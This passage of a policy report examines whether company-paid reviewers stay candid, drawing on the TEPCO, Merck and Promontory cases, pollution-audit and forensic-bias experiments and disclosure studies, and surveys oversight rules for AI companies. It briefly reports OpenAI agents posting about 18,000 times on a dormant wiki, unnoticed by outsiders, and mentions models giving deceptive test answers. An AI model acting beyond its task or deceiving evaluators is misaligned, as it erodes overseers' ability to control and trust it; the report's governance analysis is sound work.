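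TEPCO restarted one reactor at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa in 2026. *Japan's Nuclear Revival Hits a Snag as TEPCO Delays Reactor Restart* (Paraskova, 2026) reports that in November the company delayed restarting a second after finding a construction problem. Throughout these years, the committee could only advise or embarrass the company, whereas the regulator could keep its reactors shut.

### Merck's inquiry into Vioxx

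Merck withdrew its painkiller Vioxx in September 2004, after a clinical trial linked it to heart attacks and strokes. That December, as lawsuits increased, the board asked a committee of outside directors to examine how senior managers had handled the drug. The committee hired John Martin, a former federal judge who had joined the law firm Debevoise & Plimpton. In September 2006 Merck published his report, in which he concluded that senior managers had acted with integrity and had not knowingly concealed a danger.

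Martin's question was more pointed than those before the Toyota and Takata panels, because he had to consider what particular people knew and did. His client also had a great deal to lose from an unfavourable answer. Merck won most of the Vioxx cases that reached a jury, and in November 2007 it agreed to pay $4.85 billion to settle most of the others without admitting fault.

The lawsuits forced Merck to hand over internal documents, and researchers used them to publish a less flattering account in the medical journal *JAMA* in 2008. Bruce Psaty and Richard Kronmal reported that Merck's own analyses in 2001 had found higher death rates among patients taking Vioxx in Alzheimer's trials, and that the company had not promptly given the analyses to the FDA. Joseph Ross and colleagues described studies that Merck's staff or hired writers had drafted before academics became the lead authors. Both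 teams included paid consultants to the people suing Merck, so they weren't neutral either, but they quoted documents that others could read.

In 2011 Merck agreed to pay $950 million and plead guilty to promoting Vioxx for a use that regulators had not yet approved. Part of the money settled civil claims that Merck's sales staff had misled doctors about the drug's heart risks.

None of this refutes Martin's conclusion about what senior managers intended, because a company can report its data badly without senior managers plotting to do so. But someone who had read only his report would have thought too well of Merck. His conclusion was also the one the company needed, so it was weaker evidence than an unfavourable finding from the same judge would have been.

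### Conditions for candour

The table sets out how each review began, who could influence the text and what happened later. It treats Promontory's two projects separately.

| Review | Who wanted it | Who saw drafts | Was publication promised? | Who followed up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Promontory, foreclosures | Federal bank regulators | Promontory's usual practice was to show the bank, and often the regulator | Contracts published with redactions; no promise found for the full findings | The GAO and the Senate |
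| Promontory, Standard Chartered | The bank and its lawyers, while regulators were asking questions | The bank and its lawyers, who requested changes | No promise found | New York's regulator, from 2013 |
| Baker, BP | The Chemical Safety Board | Unclear | Yes | A monitor, planned for five years |
| Klein, TEPCO | The company's board | TEPCO's chairman was a member | Not in the founding notice | The committee itself and Japan's regulator |
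| Martin, Merck | The company's board | Unclear | No promise found, but Merck published the report | Courts and medical researchers |

The company paid for the review in every case, so payment alone can't explain why only some reviewers were frank. Where reviewers expected their future work to come from may matter more. Promontory's staff wrote that the firm hoped for more business from Standard Chartered. Baker had no career in refinery consulting to protect. Klein stayed at TEPCO for years and still criticised it, but the company could not take away his reputation among nuclear experts abroad.

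Klein also had leverage over TEPCO, which needed him more than he needed it. Dismissing him after July 2013 would have confirmed what he said and ruined the company's attempt to win public trust. A famous reviewer has this leverage while a company is still trying to persuade outsiders, and Paul Christiano may have it at OpenAI. The leverage weakens once the company has the licence, settlement or share sale it wanted.

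Control over wording seems to matter at least as much as pay. A company has to check a draft for factual mistakes because it knows its business better than outside reviewers do. But at Standard Chartered, lawyers whose client faced a large penalty suggested changes, and the regulators who received the final version couldn't see what those changes were. METR and Redwood Research also accepted cuts to their report on OpenAI, but they marked the ones that affected their conclusions.

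A second investigator helps because reviewers find it riskier to leave out bad news when they expect someone else to publish on the same subject. Baker's panel knew that the Chemical Safety Board's report was coming. If Promontory had known that New York would later read its emails, the analyst would probably have avoided the word "sterile".

The reviewers' government careers were a poor guide to how candid their reports would be. New York found that Promontory had softened its reports, even though its ex-regulators knew their subject best. Baker knew the least about his subject, but he could rely on the engineers working with him, and his panel wrote the harshest report of the group. Shive and Forster found that banks became less risky after hiring people from the right regulator. That is compatible with these cases, because expertise helps a company that wants to fix a problem but doesn't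 by itself make anyone willing to describe the problem to outsiders.

Frank criticism doesn't necessarily change what a company does. Klein's public rebuke of TEPCO in 2013 was about as candid as a paid adviser can be, yet the company withheld more data the following year. If he had spoken only in private, outsiders would have had even less reason to press TEPCO, but someone with the power to act on his criticism still had to do so.

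### Why famous cases mislead

These reviews became well known because of unusual circumstances. BP's panel published a severe report after a deadly explosion, and New York exposed Promontory's edits using powers that journalists and customers don't have. Journalists have nothing to report when a review finds a fault early and leads the company to fix it, preventing an accident, or when the company keeps a frank report secret.

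The distortion can make paid review look better or worse than it is. Suppose companies commission 200 reviews, half of them frank and half soft. If outsiders learn about 5% of the frank reviews and 15% of the soft ones, because scandals bring investigators, they will know of 5 frank reviews and 15 soft ones. If the percentages are reversed, because frank reports make better headlines, they will know of 15 frank reviews and 5 soft ones.

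Public reports seem franker than private ones partly because outsiders rarely see frank private reports. Donald's report at Boeing may have been one. Publication probably does encourage frankness, because reviewers who sign a public document risk their reputations, but a handful of famous cases would make publication and frankness appear linked even if publication had no effect.

Promontory gives a rough idea of how much is missing. Alt said in 2013 that the firm had taken on nearly 1,500 engagements in twelve years, and that fewer than 5% of them were formally independent reviews. That would be at most about 75 reviews. New York's findings concern one project, which may not be among them. *Promontory Reports Involving Standard Chartered Bank* (Scantling, 2017) shows that a member of the public was still filing a records request for the firm's Standard Chartered reports in 2017.

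Some of the less famous reviews probably did good. Daniel Stipano, a senior OCC lawyer, told the Senate that independent consultants' work had led banks to file thousands of suspicious activity reports and helped return hundreds of millions of dollars to customers. He was defending his own agency's practice, but undramatic results like these rarely become famous.

Banking regulators could run a fairer test because they have received many of these reports. They could pick some at random, demand the earlier drafts, and count how often a client's comments led to the removal of a finding and how often they only corrected a fact. No American agency has a comparable collection of AI safety reviews.

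## Experiments on paid assessors and on disclosure

Companies decide when to hire a former official and whom to pick, so it is hard, even with large statistical studies, to separate the effect of a hire from the reasons for it. Experimenters can avoid this problem by randomly assigning who pays an assessor, or whether an audience learns about a conflict of interest. We found no experiments on AI companies' reviewers, so the best evidence comes from experiments on pollution auditors, forensic psychologists and people giving advice in laboratories.

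### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The Indian state of Gujarat has required yearly audits of its more polluting factories since 1996. Under the original system, a plant hired and paid a private firm to measure its emissions on three visits and report to the state's pollution regulator. The rules were strict on paper. A firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, each audit team had to be recertified every two years, and the regulator could strike off auditors who filed false reports.

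Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, studied pollution audit reports that plants, auditors and the regulator all agreed were unreliable. They found that plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while proper measurements at a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, so some auditors were evidently skipping the measurements.

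Around Ahmedabad and Surat, 473 plants needed this kind of audit. Working with the regulator, the researchers randomly moved about half of them to a new system for two years. Each of these plants had to accept a randomly assigned auditor, whom the researchers paid a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool. Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, pay depended on accuracy, ranging from 35,000 rupees for auditors whose readings differed most from the colleges' to 52,500 for the most accurate half.

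Near the end of the experiment, the colleges also visited plants under the old system and found that many of the auditors' reports were false. For airborne particles, the auditors reported 7% of these plants as over the legal limit, while the colleges found 59%. The auditors placed 73% of plants between 75% and 100% of the limit, where a reading shows compliance without looking suspiciously good. The colleges found only 19% in that range.

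Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit under the old system and about 5% under the new one. Some false reporting continued, since auditors still reported 39% of plants as just below the particle limit when the colleges found 14% there.

About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants in the new system than at the others. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* puts the reduction at 28%. Nearly all of the reduction was in water pollution. Some of the difference came from a few old-system plants with extreme readings, and when the researchers capped the top 1% of readings, the difference shrank to 0.11 standard deviations.

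The dirtiest plants made almost all of the cuts in pollution, and the share of readings within the legal limit barely changed. This is probably because honest reports exposed the dirtiest plants to the harshest penalties. The regulator threatened to close plants or cut off their utilities in more than 70% of cases where pollution exceeded ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% of cases just over the limit.

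### Why no single change can take the credit

Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package because they had too few plants to test each one separately. They also expected some of the changes to fail on their own. Auditors who earn more but face no checks can keep the extra money and go on inventing readings. If plants still choose their auditors, auditors known for leniency still win business, even when someone occasionally repeats their measurements. A randomly assigned auditor paid a very low fee can't afford to measure anything.

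The data provide some evidence about the effects of individual parts of the new system. When accuracy pay began, reported pollution at plants in the new system rose by about a quarter of a standard deviation relative to the other plants. But all the auditors in the new system started receiving accuracy pay at the same time, so another change that year could have contributed. Auditors also reported more accurately at old-system plants after the colleges unexpectedly checked one of their clients in that system, which is tentative evidence that the repeat visits had an effect of their own.

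The most useful evidence for AI safety reviews comes from audit firms that worked under both systems at once, nine in the first year and fifteen in the second. These firms reported more pollution at plants in the new system than at plants that had hired them directly. However, a firm may have sent different staff to each kind of plant, and the difference within firms was too imprecise to be statistically significant when their readings were compared with the colleges'. Still, the new system did more than attract honest firms. If the same holds for AI, choosing an honest former official matters less than who selects them, who pays them and whether anyone repeats their work.

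The blogger gulzar05 (2015) called the old system a "straw-man", arguing that independent auditors would obviously do better than ones the plants chose and paid. That is a fair objection to generalising from the size of the effect, because a less flawed system would have had less room to improve. But Duflo and colleagues knew of no audit market in which the client doesn't hire the auditor, and AI companies also choose their own reviewers.

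Gujarat adopted random assignment across the state in 2015. AI companies would find it harder to copy, because the regulator had dozens of audit firms to assign, while very few organisations can assess the most advanced models. An outsider could rerun a particular test on a model, just as a college can measure a chimney again ten days later, but nobody can recheck a committee's overall judgement that a model is safe enough. Gujarat's plants cut pollution because a regulator could shut them down. The US government's testing centre has no such power, so more honest reports about AI models might change less.

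### Experts who believed they were neutral

Many of Gujarat's auditors must have known that their readings were false. A retired general or judge on a safety committee is more likely to be sincere. The best test of whether sincerity is enough to keep an assessment accurate comes from forensic psychology.

In *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?*, Daniel Murrie and colleagues paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to assess the same sex offenders from the same case files. Pacific Standard's *Bias in the Court* describes the deception. The researchers offered free training in two standard risk tests, then invited the experts back to score files for $100 each. A retired lawyer met each expert for about 15 minutes and claimed to work for the prosecution or the defence, depending on the expert's group. Only four of the 108 guessed that the case was invented.

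On the Psychopathy Checklist-Revised, experts who thought they were working for the prosecution scored the three main offenders about three points higher on average than those who thought they were working for the defence. When the researchers paired each prosecution expert with each defence expert, the prosecution expert's score was more than six points higher in 29% of pairs. Ordinary scoring error should produce such a gap in less than 3% of pairs.

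The largest effect was 0.85 standard deviations, according to *Are Forensic Experts Already Biased before Adversarial Legal Parties Hire Them?* (Neal, 2016). If scores follow a normal distribution, a randomly chosen prosecution expert would give a higher score than a randomly chosen defence expert about 73% of the time. That is a strong bias to get from a short meeting and a few hundred dollars. The bias was weaker on the second test, the Static-99, which leaves less to the assessor's judgement. Not every expert showed the bias, according to UVA Health's *Bias in the Courtroom*.

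The experts' experience did not predict how biased they were, so a long career may not protect a former official from bias either. The experts also did not recognise the bias in themselves. After the researchers sent them their scores, public employees thought private practitioners would be most vulnerable, while older experts blamed younger ones. A reviewer's honest assurance that the company has not influenced them is therefore weak evidence that it hasn't.

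Later experiments have had mixed results. Otzipka and Volbert (2026), in *The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony*, asked 159 people with relevant training to judge whether a statement alleging child abuse was credible. Which side hired them made no significant difference to their ratings, but those hired by the defence put more weight on evidence against the statement than those hired by the alleged victim's lawyers. Half of the participants used a structured method designed for intelligence analysts, which compares rival explanations in a grid, but it didn't noticeably reduce the bias.

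Otzipka and Volbert also describe an earlier team that created the bias with letters from the two sides, and another that tried a similar method and failed. These were weaker tests than Murrie's. More than half of Otzipka and Volbert's participants were students, they worked online for a voucher of €5 or €7, and they had less reason to feel loyal to a client. But the results suggest that the bias depends on the situation. Palo Alto University's *Adversarial Allegiance May Be More Likely When Evidence Is Flawed* describes research suggesting that the bias is more likely when the evidence isn't blatantly flawed and so leaves room for interpretation.

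That description fits many decisions about AI models. Paul Nakasone and a critic of OpenAI would probably agree about an unlocked server. They could more easily disagree about whether a few deceptive answers in a test are a warning or an accident, and the hiring side has more influence on questions like that. Otzipka and Volbert's result also suggests that a reviewer might reach the same conclusion whoever was paying but write a report that dwells on the reassuring evidence, much as Promontory's reports for Standard Chartered did.

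Murrie's team assigned the sides at random, so their experiment does not measure the effect of experts choosing whom to work for. Neal surveyed 206 forensic psychologists in places with the death penalty and found that 18 would take capital cases for the defence but not for the prosecution. Those 18 opposed the death penalty more strongly than colleagues who would work for any side. Another 42 would not take capital cases for anyone. In AI, people who think nobody should build these models may similarly decline a seat at a company that builds them. The remaining candidates would then be more sympathetic to the company before it had paid them anything, though severe critics sometimes accept, as Paul Christiano did.

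The forensic results could understate or overstate the bias of safety reviewers at an AI company. They could understate it because a committee member spends years with the company's managers, while Murrie's experts spent only 15 minutes with a lawyer. They could overstate it because courtroom experts know that they are there to help one side win, while a safety reviewer's job is to find problems. Committee members can also correct one another, whereas Murrie's experts worked alone.

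### When disclosure makes advice worse

Reviewers and companies often respond to doubts about independence by disclosing conflicts of interest. METR, for example, disclosed that it had used OpenAI's models for free while investigating the Hugging Face attack. In theory, readers who know about such a tie can trust the verdict less, and nobody has to give up a useful reviewer.

Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) found in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* that disclosing a conflict of interest can backfire. People usually don't discount biased advice enough, even when they know about the conflict. Advisers may also give more biased advice after disclosing a conflict, because they feel they have given fair warning or because they exaggerate to offset the discount they expect.

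Suppose an adviser who profits from high estimates privately values something at $100 but says $110. A buyer who trusts that figure overestimates by $10. After disclosing the conflict, the adviser says $125, and the buyer deducts $10 but still overestimates by $15. These figures are hypothetical, but *Keeping a Clean Reputation* (2021) describes the same pattern in the 2005 results. People correctly expected the advice to be too high but badly underestimated by how much.

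At least one direct replication has found the same effect on advisers. Sunita Sah repeated part of Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2011), *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect*, in which advisers recommended house prices to people who knew less than they did. Advice was again more biased when advisers disclosed their conflict. As in the original study, there was little sign that disclosure changed recipients' estimates or made them less accurate. Sah found that disclosure left recipients financially worse off, but only after pooling the two studies.

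In an experiment that other researchers report in *Disclosing advisor's interests neither hurts nor helps*, deceptive advice and mistrust were equally common with and without disclosure. Advisers also did not find deception more acceptable after disclosing their interests, which counts against the idea that disclosure eases their conscience.

Professional norms may explain part of the disagreement. Sah (2019), in *Conflict of interest disclosure as a reminder of professional norms*, found that disclosure can reduce bias where people believe that clients come first, and increase it where they believe that everyone looks after themselves. Former officials may bring strong norms of public service with them, but Sah's experiments don't test how long those norms last in a company that is racing its rivals.

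Reputation could also limit the damage from disclosure. *Keeping a Clean Reputation* points out that the advisers in the 2005 experiment faced no other pressure to be honest. A famous reviewer has a reputation to protect, so disclosure seems unlikely to cause a sharp increase in deliberate exaggeration at an AI company.

Unconscious bias is a more realistic worry than deliberate lying. Cain and Banker (2020) argued that disclosure works best in experiments that make it unrealistically obvious that the adviser is lying. But in medicine, bias is often unintentional. Murrie's experts could all have truthfully disclosed which side was paying them, but they could not have told the court how many points to deduct from their scores to correct for bias.

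### What audiences do with a disclosed conflict

Disclosure can make people trust advice less and yet feel more pressure to follow it. *The burden of disclosure* (Sah, Loewenstein and Cain, 2013) showed this in six experiments. People felt pressure to satisfy the personal interest that the adviser had just revealed. The pressure eased when someone else disclosed the conflict, or when people could decide in private or change their minds later. Later experiments in *Insinuation Anxiety* (Sah, Loewenstein and Cain, 2018) found that people also felt pressure because they worried that rejecting the advice would look like an accusation that the conflict had corrupted the adviser.

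This probably matters little to someone who reads about a safety review in the news, since they can ignore the reviewer without offending anyone. It could matter more in a boardroom, where a director may hesitate to question the judgement of a distinguished colleague who has just declared an interest. A serving official who meets a former boss may hesitate for the same reason.

Studies outside the laboratory mostly suggest that audiences make little use of disclosures. *Patient responses to physician disclosures of industry conflicts of interest* (Rose, Sah and colleagues, 2021) found that letters about doctors' ties to industry informed patients but did not reliably help them allow for bias in the doctors' advice. Specialists may do no better. *Study*, a Carnegie Mellon news article (Maderer, 2019), reported that disclosures had no effect on how a journal's reviewers rated papers, even when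 the papers' authors had reported conflicts. Some of those papers may not have deserved lower ratings, but the result gives little reason to expect that journalists or investors will adjust correctly for an AI reviewer's ties.

A voluntary disclosure can increase trust, because people may see it as a sign of honesty. Taha and Petrocelli (2015), in *Disclosures About Disclosures*, found that people discounted advice more when the adviser said the law required the disclosure. METR and Redwood Research voluntarily admitted that they wanted companies to keep inviting outsiders, which may have earned them more trust than a required disclosure would have.

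Disclosure has a clearer benefit when a reviewer acts against their own interest. Sah and Feiler (2020), in *The Disclosure Penalty and the Altruistic Signal*, consider a financial adviser who recommends the better of two funds even though she would earn a bonus for selling the other. Clients who don't know about the bonus can't see that she gave it up. Similarly, outsiders can appreciate the full significance of a reviewer's refusal to approve a model only if they know the company pays the reviewer.

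### Whom people trust to check AI

Surveys show that most Americans want someone other than the companies to check AI. Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) reports that 89% support independent review of the most powerful systems before release, and 80% would let the federal government block a dangerous one. In a Gallup survey, 72% said independent experts should conduct safety tests, and only 16% would let each company write its own rules.

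People agree less about who should do the checking. In a poll by Just Capital, which tracks how companies report on their conduct, the most popular choice was a federal agency like the FDA, with only 23%. Another 18% preferred a coalition of AI companies, and 20% weren't sure. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for strict limits on advanced AI, asked the slightly different question of who should determine how the technology develops. International scientific organisations, national regulators and independent scientific organisations all ranked above AI companies.

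A government background does not guarantee trust either. In another Verasight survey, 38% of Republicans trusted the government more than Anthropic on AI safety, 9% trusted Anthropic more, and more than half chose neither. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) found in February that Democrats had become more doubtful than Republicans about the government's ability to regulate AI. So a former official may reassure one party's supporters and put off the other's, depending on whom the official served.

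None of these surveys asked about a former official who reviews safety for the company that appointed them. Some people might consider such a person an independent expert, while others might see a company employee with an impressive past. Companies seem to think oversight is worth advertising. Just Capital found that companies disclosed board oversight more often than any other fact about AI, and that 119 companies disclosed nothing else about AI.

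### Two experiments that would help

We found no survey experiment on whether a former official's name, or news of a revolving-door hire, changes trust in a company's safety review. One would be fairly easy to run. Researchers could show people the same announcement of a new model, randomly varying whether the reviewer is a well-known former official or an unknown specialist, and whether the reviewer can stop the release and publish findings or only advise. Participants would then estimate how likely the model is to be safe. Another version could mention that the official used to work for the agency that tests the company's models.

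If the famous name raised trust just as much when the reviewer had no powers, the company would be gaining legitimacy without offering more scrutiny. If about half of participants trust the model, researchers would need roughly 3,100 people to have a good chance of detecting a five-point effect of the name. They would need about 12,500 to detect a five-point difference in that effect between strong and weak reviewers. The officials should come from both parties, so that political loyalty doesn't distort the result. Regulators, investors and large customers would be harder to recruit than the public, but their trust may matter more to an AI company.

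A second experiment could test whether reviewers are biased by who pays them. Researchers would give former officials and other specialists the same file on an AI model, with several serious faults hidden in it, and randomly assign each reviewer to be told that either the developer or a public body was paying. They could then count the faults each reviewer found and see how prominently the reports described them. About 44 reviewers would be enough to detect a bias as large as the biggest in Murrie's experiment, and about 175 to detect a bias half that size. It would take several times as many to learn whether former officials are any less biased than the others.

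Keeping the experiment secret would be the main difficulty, because the people qualified to review advanced models often know one another. Murrie's team has already had this problem. His colleague Marcus Boccaccini told Pacific Standard that forensic experts would probably "never believe us again", even in a study with no deception.

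## Rules on conflicts, disclosure and independence

The best-known conflict-of-interest laws restrict officials' dealings with the government and put few limits on the work a former official does for a company. Banking and accounting have rules for reviewers themselves, and AI companies now operate under agreements, state laws and voluntary promises that copy some of those rules.

### Laws that protect the old agency

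In the United States, Section 207 of Title 18, the federal criminal code, limits what people may do after leaving government. They may never contact officials on an employer's behalf to influence a specific contract, case or investigation that they worked on personally. The ban lasts two years for matters that were under their responsibility during their last year but that they did not work on personally. Senior officials also have a cooling-off period, one year for most and two for those at the very top, during which they may not lobby their old department about anything.

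Section 207 restricts former officials' contacts with the government but lets them take almost any job. Paul Nakasone left the NSA in February 2024 and joined OpenAI's board four months later. Because he was a retired general, a stricter 2017 law barred him for two years from lobbying the Defense Department or helping others lobby it behind the scenes, but that period is over. Most former civilian officials may give behind-the-scenes help as soon as they leave government. Section 207 also lets them pass purely technical information to their old agency under procedures the agency accepts, so a former tester could usually brief old colleagues about a model's faults.

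Section 208 makes it a crime for people still in government to take part in a matter that would affect their own finances, unless the agency grants a waiver. It also covers the finances of a spouse, an organisation they help direct, or an employer with whom they are negotiating. Paul Christiano seems to fall within it, because he directs the OpenAI Foundation while advising the government's testing centre. His recusal there extends to evaluations of every company's models, which makes sense because a rival's bad result could raise the value of the Foundation's stake in OpenAI. Section 208 doesn't cover a tester who hopes for a job but hasn't yet spoken to anyone about it.

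Britain relies on advice more than on criminal law. Ministers and senior civil servants used to consult the Advisory Committee on Business Appointments before taking outside jobs in the two years after leaving government. The committee could recommend conditions but couldn't punish anyone who ignored them. When Rishi Sunak became an adviser to Anthropic, for example, the committee told him not to lobby the British government for the company until two years after he had left office. In October 2025, the government closed the committee and gave the cases of former ministers to the Independent Adviser on Ministerial Standards and those of civil servants to the Civil Service Commission. The government can now also ask a former minister who seriously breaks the rules to repay severance pay.

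These rules protect government decisions, and they help outsiders a little by making government tests of AI models fairer. But a former official could obey all of them and still approve an unsafe model to please the company. The American rules on contacts cover only those made on someone else's behalf, so they don't stop a reviewer from warning a former agency about a danger. The company's confidentiality terms are more likely to prevent such a warning.

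### Rules written for reviewers

Bank regulators addressed a more similar problem in 2013, after the foreclosure reviews. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) issued guidance on consultants that banks must hire under enforcement orders. The bank still chooses and pays the consultant, but it must first check the consultant's independence and expertise. The OCC then reviews the choice and the contract, and monitors the work.

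New York's standards, first set out that year in a settlement with the accounting firm Deloitte, deal more directly with what happened to Promontory's reports. The consultant must disclose its earlier work for the bank. The regulator can talk to the consultant without the bank present, and the final report must list everyone at the bank who commented substantively on the findings. Both sets of standards depend on a regulator that orders the review or relies on it. No American regulator orders safety reviews of AI models, so if an AI company copied these standards, its reviewer would have no regulator to report to.

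The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which covers audits of listed companies, bars an audit firm from selling most kinds of consulting to a company it audits. The partner in charge of the audit must be replaced after five years. A firm also can't audit a company whose chief executive or finance chief worked on that company's audit for the firm within the previous year. A committee of independent directors hires, pays and oversees the auditor. Its members may not accept consulting fees from the company, and they can hire their own advisers at the company's expense.

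The client still pays the auditor, but the Act takes the choice of auditor away from executives, and the PCAOB inspects the audits. If Anthropic completes its planned share sale, these rules will apply to its accounts but not to its safety tests.

### Rules for AI companies in December 2026

| Rule | Standing | Who reviews | Conflicts of interest | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's restructuring agreements | Binding on OpenAI | A committee of the charity's board, with a chair who is not on the company's board | "Robust" policies, no details | A yearly report on progress towards the mission |
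| California's SB 53 | In force | The company decides whether to use outsiders | No rule for reviewers | A safety framework, and a report with each new model |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Audits start in 2028 | An outside auditor, every year | The auditor must be independent | The state has no explicit right to the full report |
| EU code of practice | Voluntary way to comply with the EU's AI Act | Outside evaluators, with exceptions | Evaluators must be independent | Summaries, where needed to manage risk |
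| FRONTIER Act | Bill in Congress | A yearly auditor, plus a licensed organisation for the largest developers | No financial interest; pay can't depend on results | Redacted reports within 30 days |
| White House accord | Voluntary | An internal team, an outside auditor and a board committee | "Independent", with no definition reported | Nothing in the reported wording |

OpenAI's agreements give a committee the strongest powers. Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) can halt a release even when the applicable risk thresholds would permit it, so OpenAI can't weaken the committee simply by relaxing its own safety policy. The chair must receive all information the company's directors regularly receive, plus anything else they get about AI safety and security. If the charity and the company disagree about what staff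 and resources the charity needs, the charity's board decides and the company provides them free.

The agreements are much weaker on conflicts of interest. The memorandum doesn't specify what a "robust" policy should contain, and it lets the company's board decide which of its directors are independent. State officials can meet members of the Foundation's Mission & Strategy Committee twice a year, but the memorandum doesn't provide for such meetings with the SSC.

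Delaware asked for at least two directors, including the SSC's chair, who stay off the company's board, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). Christiano meets that condition. California's text asks for "at least one current NFP director" (the NFP is the charity) besides the chair. Read literally, that means someone who was already a director in October 2025, and Christiano was not. The purpose is the same either way, so California may well be satisfied.

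California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. They must disclose how much outsiders helped assess each new model, but they don't have to involve any. In May, OpenAI wrote a separate framework to comply with this law and the EU code. Not For Private Gain compared it with the company's older Preparedness Framework, which commits OpenAI to work with third parties on tests. The new framework says only that OpenAI "may solicit and obtain input". This weaker commitment is the one with legal force, because OpenAI faces penalties under SB 53 for breaking the new framework.

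Illinois went further in July 2026, when it became the first state to require independent audits, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The requirement applies to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, and Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* puts the penalties at up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. But the auditor checks whether a company follows its own standards, as the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) explains, so a company with lax standards can pass. DLA Piper (2026) points out that no state body has an explicit right to see the unredacted report. The company only has to keep a copy while it deploys a frontier model and for five years afterward.

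The EU code asks signatories to have independent outsiders evaluate their riskiest models, unless a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company can't find anyone qualified. It also sets deadlines for reporting serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. Those deadlines don't clearly cover a case that Constantin (2026) described in *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*. OpenAI's agents had written about 18,000 posts on a dormant German-language wiki, which was neither a clear security breach nor a serious harm. Reuters reported that OpenAI's leaders had known for weeks without disclosing it. An outside reviewer working inside the company may be the only outsider who could hear about such events early.

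### The audit bill that OpenAI partly supports

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) has more complete rules for reviewers than any other AI measure covered here. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists three Republican and three Democratic sponsors and shows no action since the bill went to committee on July 23. In September, Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, endorsed the bill's audit requirement. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* says OpenAI supports only parts of the bill but had never backed a federal audit mandate before.

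Developers that have spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years would need a yearly audit to check whether they follow their own framework. Neither the developer nor the auditor could have a financial interest in the other. The auditor would have to name everyone who worked on the audit and disclose their conflicts of interest.

Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the same period would also have to hire an organisation licensed by the Commerce Department. That organisation would judge whether the framework is good enough, which Illinois's auditors won't do. The test is whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risks, and two honest assessors could easily disagree about that.

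Several details would make it harder for a company to hide bad news. The licensed organisation would report to the government and the company simultaneously, at least every six months, and would have to describe any limits on its access. The company would have 14 days to say how it will fix the problems, and the organisation would then have seven days to say whether the plan is adequate. Officials could read the unredacted report and challenge excessive redactions.

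The government would have to revoke an organisation's licence if models it had passed turned out to lack adequate safeguards, unless it had warned of the problem and recommended an adequate fix. This threat resembles the loss of future business that keeps certifiers honest in Strausz's model. The bill weakens it somewhat by making licensed organisations immune from almost all lawsuits over catastrophes.

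Under the bill, the developer would still choose its own assessor. The bill sets no cooling-off period for assessors who want to join a company they have assessed, and leaves most of the conflict rules to a Commerce Department official. The bill would also block state laws on the same subjects. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan lists the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets, so Illinois's audits might never begin.

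### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed an accord that calls for four layers of control. Each company should monitor its models, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an independent outside auditor or evaluator to check it again, and have an independent committee of directors oversee the results. webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) quotes much of the accord's text.

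The accord creates no new regulatory requirements (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the accord only "a start", while the presidential adviser David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

On December 3, after meeting the administration's AI task force, the companies agreed to form the internal team and hire the auditor by December 31. They made a weaker commitment on oversight by directors. Each company "will aim to" have its independent committee of directors meet by January 31, 2027, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post. Stan (2026) pointed out in *AI labs agree to hire external safety auditors by 31 December* that the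 auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

Six companies therefore have four weeks to hire auditors from a very small field. Some may pick a firm that already works for them, and nothing in the reported wording would prevent it. A company could also fill its committee with famous former officials, give them no staff or right to publish, and still meet the accord's terms. The accord is still useful because the public now knows each company has promised an audit. If a company publishes nothing about its audit in 2027, outsiders will have some reason to suspect a bad result.

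### Model terms: choosing and keeping reviewers

None of these measures covers everything the evidence suggests a review needs. The model terms of reference below could apply to a board committee or, with shorter deadlines, to a one-off inquiry. They set the same rules for former officials as for other reviewers, because a government career has been a poor predictor of how candid a reviewer will be.

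A body that the executives don't control should approve every reviewer, so that the company can't pick lenient ones. The evidence for this is fairly strong but indirect. Gujarat's auditors became far more honest when plants stopped choosing and paying them, but other things changed at the same time. Requiring approval would slow appointments. Companies will also object that few people understand advanced models and that an outside panel might choose someone who doesn't. A veto over the company's candidates, like the one Anthropic's Trust has over outside reviewers of a Risk Report, would lose less expertise than assigning reviewers at random.

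Reviewers should receive a fixed, published fee, hold no shares in the company or its rivals, and do no other paid work for the company. These rules remove the most visible reasons to favour the company, and the studies of FDA advisers are good evidence that ties to the company under review matter. Technology companies often use equity to attract directors, so the cash fee would need to be generous. Generous pay also answers the objection from Strausz's model that badly paid reviewers have little to lose by cheating.

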